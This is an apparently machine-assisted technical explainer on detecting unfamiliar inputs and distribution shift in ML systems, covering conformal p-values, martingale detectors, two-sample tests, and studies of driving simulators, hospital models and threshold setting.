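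The proof covers autoencoders that only multiply and add. Bouman and Heskes extend the result to a simple non-linear network and report the same behaviour in experiments on tables and real images. Their theorem shows that such inputs exist but not how often a car or robot would meet one, so developers could still find the score useful for the anomalies they expect. They would need to check separately whether the values, or the code, lie in the normal range, though Bouman and Heskes warn that checking distances within the code can also fail.

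### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues think these failures have no simple fix. An OOD detector is meant to establish whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a confidence score measures only how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and a distance score measures only how unusual the model's features are. For example, if an aeroplane has the one feature that a classifier uses to tell cats from dogs, the classifier will confidently call it a cat.

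To find out how much a better score could achieve, Li and colleagues compared six existing scores on twelve networks. For each network, they also trained an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on examples of both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. The best of the six scores always fell short of the oracle. Even with the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95 on a hard set of unfamiliar classes. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses the network's features. This is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might separate more of the inputs. However, ordinary detectors lack the oracle's advantage of being trained on the unfamiliar data.

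The usual remedies did not help much in their tests:

- Training a network to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection on most benchmarks, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have handled.
- Adding an "unknown" class worked only for unknowns like those in training. A network that learned from cups and skyscrapers as its unknowns could recognise bottles and cans but not hamsters.
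- Averaging over several plausible versions of a model works less well as training data accumulate, because the versions come to agree with one another, even about unfamiliar inputs.

They conclude that developers should first decide whether the system should cope with a change or flag it. For example, a car that can handle rain doesn't need to flag it.

Part of this criticism matters less for a monitor meant to predict failures. A photo with two objects is familiar, so low confidence is a mistake for OOD detection, but the classifier may well mislabel the photo, so an alarm could be useful. *VOLTA* (2026) describes earlier work showing that the trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting failures also affects many scores that beat softmax confidence on unfamiliar data. The aeroplane is a problem by either standard because the model is confident and wrong.

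### From a score to a p-value

None of these scores has a natural threshold. An energy of −3 might be alarming for one network and ordinary for another. *Conformal anomaly detection* solves this by ranking each new score among the scores of known normal examples. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Split the normal records into a training set and a *calibration set*.
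2. Fit the anomaly score, here called the *nonconformity score*, using only the training set.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples.
4. Score the new input and count the calibration scores that are at least as large. Its *p-value* is (count + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Raise an alarm if the p-value is no larger than a chosen level α.

The method works with any score, and the scored item can be a whole run. Suppose developers score a coding agent's runs by the number of steps, and nine normal calibration runs took 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 21, 24, 29 and 41. A new run takes 26 steps. Two calibration runs took at least as many, so the p-value is (2 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.3, which is unremarkable. A run of 90 steps is longer than all nine calibration runs, so its p-value is (0 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.1.

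A run of 900 steps would also get 0.1, the lowest value possible with nine calibration runs, so an alarm level of 5% would never trigger. Developers need at least 19 calibration examples to use a level of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to use the same examples for both training and calibration when data are scarce, but the guarantees are weaker.

The guarantee that a normal run raises an alarm with probability at most α follows from symmetry. If the new run is normal and nothing distinguishes it from the nine calibration runs, it is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has the highest score one time in ten. This argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the same runs is equally probable, but it doesn't require the score to be useful. A random score that ignored the run would have the same guarantee,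 but it would flag anomalies no more often than normal runs.

The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples and a level of 1%, the false-alarm rate averages 1%, but any particular calibration set has about a 14% chance of producing a rate above 2%.

Even a correct false-alarm rate can produce too many alarms when a system checks its inputs often. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a level of 0.001 for readings taken every 10 seconds, which should give a false alarm about once every three hours. At 20 camera frames per second, the same level would give one every 50 seconds. One response is to choose the alarms from a whole batch of p-values in a way that limits the share that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues did this on a standard dataset with a target of 20%. In their example, 18% of the alarms were false and the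 detector found 99% of the anomalies. But a moving car can't wait for a large batch, so its monitor has to combine the evidence as the frames arrive.

### Combining p-values over time

Cai and Koutsoukos, who work at Vanderbilt University, combine successive p-values with a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected value stays constant as long as the data are normal. For a single p-value p, their version is

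M = ∫₀¹ ε p^(ε−1) dε = (1/p − 1 + ln p)/(ln p)²

A p-value of 0.01 gives M ≈ 4.45, and a p-value of 0.5 gives about 0.64. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be on normal data, M averages 1.

A *cumulative-sum detector* then adds up the excess. At each step t it computes

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + M_t − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The constant δ drains the sum during normal operation. With one p-value per step, δ has to be greater than 1, or S would tend to climb on normal data. The table uses made-up p-values with δ = 1.5 and τ = 8.

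| Frame | p-value | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.45 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.09 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.45 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 4.45 | 7.13 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 4.45 | 10.08 (alarm) |

The single odd frame at step 2 has little effect, and its contribution starts to fade immediately, but three odd frames in a row set off the alarm.

Cai and Koutsoukos built two detectors on this principle. One uses a variational autoencoder, which produces a range of possible codes for each frame. The detector samples N codes, rebuilds the frame from each, turns the N reconstruction errors into p-values, and multiplies their terms inside the integral to get M for that frame. The other uses *deep support vector data description* (SVDD), a network trained to map normal images close to a central point, and scores each frame by its distance from that point.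 This detector gets one p-value per frame and computes M over a sliding window of the last N frames, with no cumulative sum.

M grows very quickly when it combines many p-values. Ten values of 0.01 give about 180 million. The published formula adds M itself, but Cai and Koutsoukos use its logarithm in the runs they plot. The logarithm of 180 million is about 19, so with δ = 6 the sum rises by 13 per frame. It would pass 156, one of their reported thresholds, on the twelfth frame, or after 0.6 seconds at 20 frames per second.

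### The braking and steering experiments

The main test first appeared in Cai and Koutsoukos's 2020 conference paper, *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. It uses an emergency braking system in a driving simulator. A car approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. One network estimates the distance from camera images, and another controls the brakes. The simulator has a rain setting from 0 to 100, but the training images covered only 0 to 20. The rain changed the images but not the grip of the tyres. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by up to about 9 metres and the car hit the vehicle in front.

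They simulated 200 runs, of which 108 stayed within the training range and 92 went above it. They measured the delay from the frame in which the rain passed 20. The table gives some settings from the 2022 paper, including versions with a *saliency map*, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that most affect the distance estimate.

| Detector | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Missed in 92 rainy runs | Average delay | Median computing time per frame |
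|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, N = 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.90 s | 15 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 s | 31 ms |
| Autoencoder, N = 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 s | 65 ms |
| Autoencoder with saliency map, N = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 s | 36 ms |
| SVDD, N = 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 s | 2.4 ms |
| SVDD, N = 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 s | 2.3 ms |

At 97 km/h, a car travels about 25 metres during the 0.93-second delay, a quarter of the initial distance. But the rain increased gradually, and the distance estimate was still accurate when the rain had only just passed 20. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the later alarms with a saliency map better match the growth of the error. The autoencoder with N = 20 takes 65 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, although they write that the computing times are far below that interval.

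The near-perfect counts are weaker evidence than they look. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for values of δ and τ that met targets for delay and false alarms, apparently on the same 200 runs, so the table doesn't show how the detectors would do on new ones. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 108 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per run. They also defined a false alarm as an alarm in light rain, whether or not the car would have stopped in time.

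The steering experiment comes closer to comparing alarms with failures. A network steered a simulated car around a right-hand corner on a road painted with black lines designed to mislead it. The position of the lines changed from run to run. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs with painted lines, and the car crashed in 69 of them. If a crash counts as a failure, the detection rate was 100% and the precision within these runs was 66%. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open how to tell a harmful pattern from a harmless one using the images alone. They report no average delay for this experiment and no count of false alarms on unpainted roads.

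They also tried the detectors on real recordings from Ford. The training data came from one drive in cloudy weather on freeways and bridges, and the unfamiliar data came from a sunny drive through residential streets. The detectors raised no false alarms in 50 normal sequences, and their average delay was between 1.4 and 2.3 seconds. This was a fairly easy test, since the weather and the type of road both changed. Koutsoukos's slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a harder one. A related detector was trained on airport images of aeroplanes and ground vehicles, and had to recognise people as something new. Its AUROC on these separate images was about 0.85.

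### Consecutive frames are not exchangeable

The conformal guarantee assumes that the order of the data carries no information. Camera frames break this assumption because each one looks almost the same as the one before. In one of the normal braking runs, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly, and the p-values stayed low until the sign was out of view.

This matters most for a detector that looks for several low p-values in a row. If frames were independent, three consecutive p-values of 0.01 or less would occur by chance about once in a million frames, or once in 14 hours of normal driving at 20 frames per second. If the three frames are nearly identical, the chance is close to one in a hundred. Similar frames also make the calibration set effectively smaller than it seems. The braking detectors used 2,040 calibration images, but a run lasts about 140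 frames, so these could come from as few as 15 runs.

In the first of the two Vanderbilt papers, from 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos claimed that the p-values from the autoencoder's N samples are independent and evenly spread. In the 2022 paper they wrote that they are not, because all N samples depend on the same frame. For the SVDD detector they chose a window of 10 frames after finding that the correlation between scores drops below 0.1 when the frames are more than 9 apart. Neighbouring frames inside the window are still correlated, and they accept that its p-values may not be independent. Without independence, the martingale is still a reasonable way to accumulate evidence, but it doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, so its threshold has to come from trials.

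A simple remedy is to use only about every tenth frame, but at 20 frames per second this leaves half a second between checks. Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle the recordings before splitting them, which mixes the training and calibration frames but can't make the frames of a new drive independent of one another.

Statisticians have developed other approaches for data that arrive in sequence. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) lists several. One is adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the alarm level in response to recent results. The paper also lists proofs that the standard method still works for many dependent processes, with a somewhat weaker guarantee. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) describes a method that gives the calibration scores different weights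 and raises an alarm when a new score exceeds a weighted percentile of them. However, a detector that keeps adjusting to recent data may accept a slowly developing fault as normal.

Developers can also treat a whole drive as the unit, since separate drives are much closer to exchangeable than consecutive frames. They record the highest frame score in each of 99 normal drives, and raise an alarm in a new drive as soon as one frame scores higher than all 99. The chance of any false alarm during a normal drive is then at most 1%, however strongly its frames depend on each other. The same approach suits the coding agent, whose runs are already separate. Setting a single threshold takes 99 complete drives, however, and the guarantee still fails if the calibration drives took place in summer and the new one is in winter.

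## Detecting a shift across many inputs

Some changes, such as the rise in pneumonia cases described earlier, show up only in a tally over many inputs. Suppose 10% of the drives in a lane-keeping car's reference data were on wet roads, and the share rises to 15% when the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainier region. In 20 drives, the expected number of wet ones rises from two to three, too small a change to notice. In 1,000 drives, it rises from 100 to 150, whereas chance would rarely move the count by more than about 20.

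Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, call this a *subgroup shift*. They trained a network to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Of the cases serious enough to refer to a specialist, it detected 79% in Indian patients but only 50% in Native American patients, though the Native American group had just 261 test images. At a clinic that mostly served Native American patients, the detection rate could be well below the overall 66%, even though each of the clinic's images would resemble some of the training images.

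If the records include attributes such as each patient's ethnicity or whether the road was wet, a monitor can detect a shift in them by counting. Koch and colleagues point out that the attributes that matter are often unrecorded or unknown, so a monitor has to compare the images themselves.

### Windows, summaries and repeated tests

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes a procedure that later studies have followed. Developers collect a batch of recent inputs, reduce each input to a few numbers, and run a *two-sample test* against the reference data. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same source.

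The batch of recent inputs is called a *window*. A longer window contains more data, but it delays the alarm and mixes inputs from after a sudden change with older ones. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, monitored a model that predicts deaths in hospital. They used a 14-day window, partly because the average patient stayed just under two weeks, and moved it forward a day at a time.

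*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared 500 chest X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one. The researchers left 30 days between the periods so that the same patients would not appear in both. When the pandemic reduced the number of patients, they lengthened the period until it contained 500 images.

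In this design the earlier period moves forward too, so the test can miss a drift that is small over two months but large over two years. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes a method with the same problem, which compares a network's predicted classes over the latest k points with those over the latest 2k. A fixed reference avoids the problem, provided that the reference covers every season.

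Developers reduce each input to a few numbers because two-sample tests lose power on data with thousands of dimensions. They can use an autoencoder's compressed representation, or the class probabilities that the monitored model already computes. The second method is known as *black box shift detection*. With either method, the test can miss a shift because different inputs can produce the same numbers.

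Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a monitor tests ten class probabilities at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten tests would use 0.5%. Even one daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year. Rabanser and colleagues correct for the number of dimensions but not for repeated windows, and Kore and colleagues make no correction, so some of their alarms could be due to chance.

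### Three two-sample tests

The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares one number at a time. For every value z, it takes the fraction of each sample at or below z, written F(z), and finds the largest gap between the two fractions:

D = max_z |F_reference(z) − F_new(z)|

For example, suppose a network's confidence is at most 0.9 in 20% of the reference frames and in 45% of the new ones. If no other confidence value gives a larger gap, D is 0.25.

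*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares several numbers at once. It uses a measure of similarity between two items, such as κ(a, b) = e^(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With r and r′ for different reference items, and s and s′ for different new items,

MMD² = average κ(r, r′) + average κ(s, s′) − 2 × average κ(r, s)

Suppose the reference items are 0 and 1, the new items are 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.37, and the average similarity between a reference item and a new item is 0.10, so MMD² is 0.37 + 0.37 − 0.20, or about 0.53. To get a p-value, a program pools the samples, splits them at random many times, and calculates the fraction of splits whose MMD² is at least as large as the original.

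MMD can detect changes that Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests miss when run on each variable separately. When a car moves left within its lane, its distance to the left line falls and its distance to the right line rises. If a fault makes the two estimates rise and fall together, each may keep its usual range, so testing them one at a time finds nothing. MMD can detect the fault because the pairs of values have changed. However, MMD compares every item with every other, so doubling the sample quadruples the computation.

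Developers can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. They train it on half of each sample and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. With 100 test items, it must get at least 61 right to show a shift at the 5% level, but with 10,000 items about 51% is enough. Developers don't have to specify in advance what kind of difference to look for, and engineers can look at the items that the classifier most confidently labels as new. However, training uses half the data, which is a serious drawback when the window is small.

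### How many samples to use

For two samples of size n, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n).

| Samples in each group | Critical gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 |

When a fraction w of the inputs changes and the rest stay the same, the true gap can't exceed w. If 5% of a car's frames now come from a new kind of tunnel in which the network always fails, the true gap is at most 0.05, and a test with 100 samples will almost always miss it. With 10,000 samples, the test will usually flag a gap of 0.03, even if it comes from a slightly brighter camera that doesn't affect lane detection.

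Correcting for repeated tests makes small samples even less useful. For a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm in a year of daily tests, the developers could run each test at a significance level of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%. The critical gap for 100 samples would then rise from 0.19 to 0.31.

One response is to decide in advance the smallest gap worth detecting. A critical gap of 0.05 requires about 1,480 samples in each group. Detecting a true gap of 0.05 reliably requires more, because random variation will often push the measured gap below 0.05. This choice only sets how large a change must be to trigger an alarm, and its size doesn't show how serious the change is.

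### An early comparison on small images

Rabanser and colleagues tested these methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, the set of small photos described earlier. They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing examples of one class. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected (10%, 50% or 100%). The table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected, averaged over both datasets and five random splits.

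| Method | 10 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Raw pixels, Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
| Classifier for old and new data | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Testing the monitored model's class probabilities, with one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test per class and a Bonferroni correction, worked best overall, but detection rates varied widely with the type of change and the share of images affected. The method always detected the change with 20 samples when every image was a zero and some were also rotated or shifted. If the only change was that some zeros were missing, it detected this 7% of the time with 100 samples and 70% with 10,000. When a change affected only 10% of the images, the average detection rate was 25% with 100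 samples and 66% with 10,000.

Some shifts the tests detected were harmless. In one experiment, the reference images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test found the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate. The official training and test sets of MNIST also differed, mainly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not harm the classifier.

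### Evidence from hospitals

The best evidence on real data comes from medicine. The models in these studies are decision aids, not autonomous systems, because a doctor decides what to do with the result. The main studies also replayed past records instead of monitoring a model in live use.

Kore and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Ontario. A network classified each image for 14 findings. They applied MMD to the network's outputs combined with an autoencoder's encoding of the image, and the test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and, after a delay, the end of the first wave. The network's average AUROC hardly changed over the same period.

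The alarm may still have been useful, because the AUROC covered only the 14 findings. COVID-19 was not one of them, so the AUROC can't show how well the network would work for patients with the new disease. Averages can also hide changes. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings were more sensitive. The answers counted as correct came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and that software might also become less accurate when the patients change.

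Detection depended heavily on sample size. Kore and colleagues added male patients to the new data, up to an extra 50% of the sample. With 500 images in each group, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once they added 40%. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Sensitivity also varied between patient groups, for reasons the researchers could not explain. With 4,000 images, adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 triggered an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65.

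They argue that an alarm is useful even if measured accuracy has not changed, because a hospital can use it to decide when to pay for a new set of correct answers. In a simplified version of their example, a model is right for 92% of men and 80% of women, and each month the hospital checks it on the same 90 men and 10 women, which gives an accuracy of about 91%. If the patients change to 90% women, the true accuracy falls to about 81%, but the monthly check still gives 91% until the hospital updates the sample.

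Subasri and colleagues studied the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They applied MMD to the outputs of the model that predicts deaths, and chose 1,000 hospital stays per test and a p-value threshold of 0.01. The method detected differences between age groups, between types of hospital, and in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found no significant shift between the sexes, or when two hospitals upgraded a third blood test. Comparing the whole pandemic with earlier data showed no shift either, but the 14-day windows showed one in April 2020.

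The detected shifts often came with worse predictions, though not for all patients. After the changes in blood testing, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but a measure based on precision fell by 0.26. They report that retraining after alarms raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic. This implies that the old model scored at most 0.56, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.75 or more it had scored on each of the main diagnostic groups they describe.

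Alarms matched drops in accuracy more closely in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, which covers a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. Its tests flagged sudden changes in the maker of the X-ray machine and in the patients' ages, and the model's AUROC fell in every case. The researchers introduced these sudden changes on purpose, so the result is weaker evidence about gradual drift.

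Koch and colleagues simulated shifts in 130,486 retinal images. A classifier trained to tell old data from new worked best, though the same method did badly on small samples in *Failing Loudly*. With 500 images from each group for training and 500 for testing, it always detected a shift towards lower-quality images or towards patients with other diseases. A shift to patients of one sex was much harder to detect, and even with 30,000 training images the classifier detected it only 79% of the time. Missing that shift would have done little harm, because the disease model's sensitivity was 66% for both sexes.

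### Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built a shift that could not change the model's outputs. A network's last layer computes each output as a weighted sum of features, so some changes in the features cancel out. If an output is 2h₁ − h₂, for example, adding 1 to h₁ and 2 to h₂ leaves it the same. The two chest X-ray networks in the study had 1,024 features and 18 outputs, so the features could move in more than 1,000 independent directions without changing any output.

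Badea and colleagues moved the features in such directions by three different amounts in each network. With windows of 200 images, an MMD test on a summary of the features raised an alarm all six times, while a test on the five outputs they were studying raised none. They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, rotation and changes in brightness. The feature test detected 97% of these cases and the output test detected 52%.

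The study measured harm as the increase in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer, which is 1 or 0. Of the signals tested, the average change in the predicted probabilities best predicted this increase. Its typical error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for guessing the average harm seen in other types of shift. Signals from the features did no better than that guess. This favours monitoring the outputs, but the Brier score is computed from the predicted probabilities, so changes in the two are bound to be related. When harm was measured as the loss of AUROC, an MMD score on the features ranked best.

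The shifts were artificial, and both networks fell short of the study's minimum AUROC of 0.75, scoring 0.73 and 0.71. In a further experiment on two networks that scored above 0.76, the harmless changes again triggered every test on the features and none of the tests on the outputs. This is stronger evidence for distinguishing detectable shifts from harmful ones than for any ranking of the signals.

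Developers can get more direct evidence of whether a shift is harmful by checking the model against a few correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest taking the inputs that a classifier most confidently labels as new, having a person label them with the correct answers, and measuring the model's accuracy. In their experiments, this separated harmful shifts from harmless ones and required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the samples. The method still needs a person who can provide the answers, and it can't reveal harm among inputs the classifier misses.

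### SafeML and driving data

The sample-size arithmetic also applies to vehicles and software agents, as does the warning that a detectable shift may be harmless. The sample sizes themselves don't apply to consecutive camera frames, which are far less independent than X-rays of different patients. Whole drives or runs are closer to the hospital case, so the developers of a coding agent could compare 1,000 runs before a change to one of its tools with 1,000 runs after. A single car can't complete enough separate drives to warn its driver in time.

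*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes monitoring a single vehicle for shifts across many inputs. During training, the method stores the distribution of the input features for each class. In operation, it collects a buffer of new inputs and measures how far their distributions are from the stored ones, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance or one of several alternatives. The car continues driving if the distance is small and might ask the driver to take over if it is large.

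The first experiments used simple artificial datasets and simulated attacks on a computer network, but no driving data. They also included an attempt to estimate the classifier's accuracy from the distance. On one artificial dataset, the estimate for a linear classifier was 77% with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and 99% with another measure, but the classifier's true accuracy in the worst test was 51%. No straight line can separate the classes in that dataset, so the classifier fails even when there is no shift for the distance to measure.

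*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) describes later revisions, one of which adds p-values obtained by resampling the data. Another estimates how large the buffer has to be, and gives 120 or 140 samples for simulated driving data, depending on the method. At 20 frames per second, 140 frames take 7 seconds. If the monitor keeps only every tenth frame to reduce correlation, filling the buffer takes 70 seconds, in which a car at 97 km/h travels nearly 2 kilometres. The estimate may be too low, because it relies on separating batches of correctly classified inputs from batches of misclassified ones, whereas in live operation errors may be a small minority of the inputs in the buffer.

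Farhad and colleagues also replace the yes-or-no alarm with a continuous score, so that a car could, for example, require lower uncertainty near a school. They fit the score to batches of traffic-sign images with known proportions of corrupted pictures. The relationship between distance and error may differ for kinds of corruption missing from those batches.

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested the method on nuImages, a set of real street scenes. They cut out the labelled objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes, and compared each class's accuracy with the distance between its training and test images. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 98%. Barriers, the class with the lowest accuracy, also had a large distance, and they concluded that distance and accuracy are correlated. The test isn't fully independent, since Tavakoli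 Kolagari is also an author of the original SafeML paper.

However, they made their test set by randomly splitting the dataset's validation images and introduced no change in weather, place or time. The result may therefore show only that varied classes are harder to recognise. In their discussion, they also seem to say the opposite, that the distance is greater even where accuracy is better. They set no alarm threshold, and their program was too slow to run in a moving car.

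## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Failures of a released system are usually rare, which limits what any threshold can achieve. Suppose that 10 runs in 10,000 fail, and that a detector catches 90% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,990), so its precision, the share of alarms that are real failures, is about 8%.

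In general, if a share π of runs fail, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate,

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, precision depends far more on f than on d. In the example, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% adds one true alarm and raises precision to only 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to 47%. The original detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the runs fail, so precision on such a set is a poor guide to precision in use.

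### From an alarm budget to a threshold

Developers can choose a threshold based on how many alarms people have time to review. If an agent completes 10,000 runs a day and reviewers can handle 30 alarms, the alarm can go off on 0.3% of runs. The developers score a sample of recent runs and set the threshold at the score that only 0.3% of them exceed. They don't need to know which runs failed, because failures are too rare to change the total much. The sample has to be large, however. In a sample of 10,000 runs, about 30 exceed the threshold, and that number typically varies by five or six by chance. In a sample of 1,000, only about three do, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

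A higher threshold misses more failures. How many more depends on how far the scores of failures and successes overlap. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, the 90% and 1% in the example put the centres of the curves 3.6 standard deviations apart, which gives these results for 10,000 runs with 10 failures:

| Alarms to review | True | False | Failures missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
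| 109 | 9.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 30 | 7.8 | 22 | 2.2 | 26% |
| 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 60% |

The AUROC is 0.995 in every row because it does not depend on the threshold or on how rare failures are. Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, especially in the tails, where the threshold lies, so developers have to measure the detection rate at the threshold they choose.

If the review can wait until evening, reviewers could instead take the 30 highest-scoring runs of each day. Their workload then stays the same when scores drift upwards, but they may not notice the drift unless someone also counts the runs above a fixed threshold. A self-driving car needs the fixed threshold because its alarms have to come during the drive. If its detector checks three seconds of driving at a time, it makes 1,200 checks an hour, so a limit of one false alarm in ten hours allows one in every 12,000 checks.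 The right limit also depends on how much harm a false alarm does, since a needless emergency stop does more harm than a needless look at a log.

Henriksson (2023), in the Chalmers doctoral thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, uses a *risk-coverage* curve to connect the threshold to a safety requirement. Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the model's error rate on those inputs. Suppose a model is wrong on 500 of 10,000 inputs, and the 1,000 inputs with the highest anomaly scores contain 300 of these errors. Rejecting those 1,000 inputs reduces coverage to 90% and risk from 5% to 2.2%. If the requirement is a risk of at most 1%, the developers have to lower the threshold and reject more inputs. They may find that no useful level of coverage meets the requirement, because the remaining errors have ordinary scores.

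### The SelfOracle study

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, carried a threshold through to simulated crashes. Their monitor, SelfOracle, scores the images from a car's front camera and should raise an alarm several seconds before the car hits something or leaves the road. They built it as follows:

1. They recorded 124,638 images of normal driving on three tracks.
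2. They trained an autoencoder on these images and computed the reconstruction error of each one.
3. They fitted a *gamma distribution*, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors.
4. They chose an acceptable false-alarm rate ε and set the threshold at the value that the fitted curve exceeds with probability ε.
5. In operation, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last k frames and raises an alarm if the average reaches the threshold. The averaging keeps a single odd frame from setting it off.

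For an error x, the gamma density is

f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α)

where α is the shape, β is the rate, Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1, and the mean is α/β. For one type of autoencoder, the best fit had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error was about 0.038. A target of 5% then puts the threshold near 0.056, a target of 1% near 0.065, and a target of 0.1% near 0.076.

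Stocco and colleagues fitted a curve to the errors recorded in normal driving because few of them were large. Simple counting would put the false-alarm rate at zero for any threshold above the largest recorded error. The curve gives a small positive rate, but that rate is only as accurate as the curve's tail. They justify using a gamma distribution by assuming that the error in each pixel follows a bell curve, which makes the sum of the squared errors roughly gamma-distributed. If the pixels were also independent and equally variable, the shape parameter would be half the number of pixel values, which is in the thousands. The fitted shape parameter is 15, which corresponds to only 30 independent, equally variable values, so the curve's match to the recorded errors is a better justification than the assumption about pixels.

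The SelfOracle tests consisted of 72 simulated drives, one for each combination of three driving networks, three tracks and eight conditions. Each drive was two laps at up to 30 miles per hour. One condition matched the training data, and the others added a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog, or the cycle together with one kind of weather. These effects grew and faded over 60 seconds. In normal conditions, all three networks could drive several laps without crashing.

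Stocco and colleagues counted alarms by cutting the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. A failure window ends 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a crash or a departure from the road. An alarm in a failure window counts as a success, an alarm in a normal window counts as false, and an alarm in the 50 frames before the failure comes too late to count. The study recorded 765 failures, but only 526 had a usable window before them, presumably because the others followed too soon after an earlier failure.

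The table gives the totals for the drives in altered conditions. The variational autoencoder is the type that Cai and Koutsoukos used, and the simple autoencoder has a single hidden layer. The *LSTM*, a network with a memory, predicts each frame from the frames before it. DeepRoad is an earlier method that measures how far an input image is from the training images.

| Method | AUROC | Failures anticipated, 5% setting | False alarms | Precision | Failures anticipated, 1% setting | False alarms | Precision |
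|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 405 of 526 (77%) | 1,027 | 28% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 619 | 32% |
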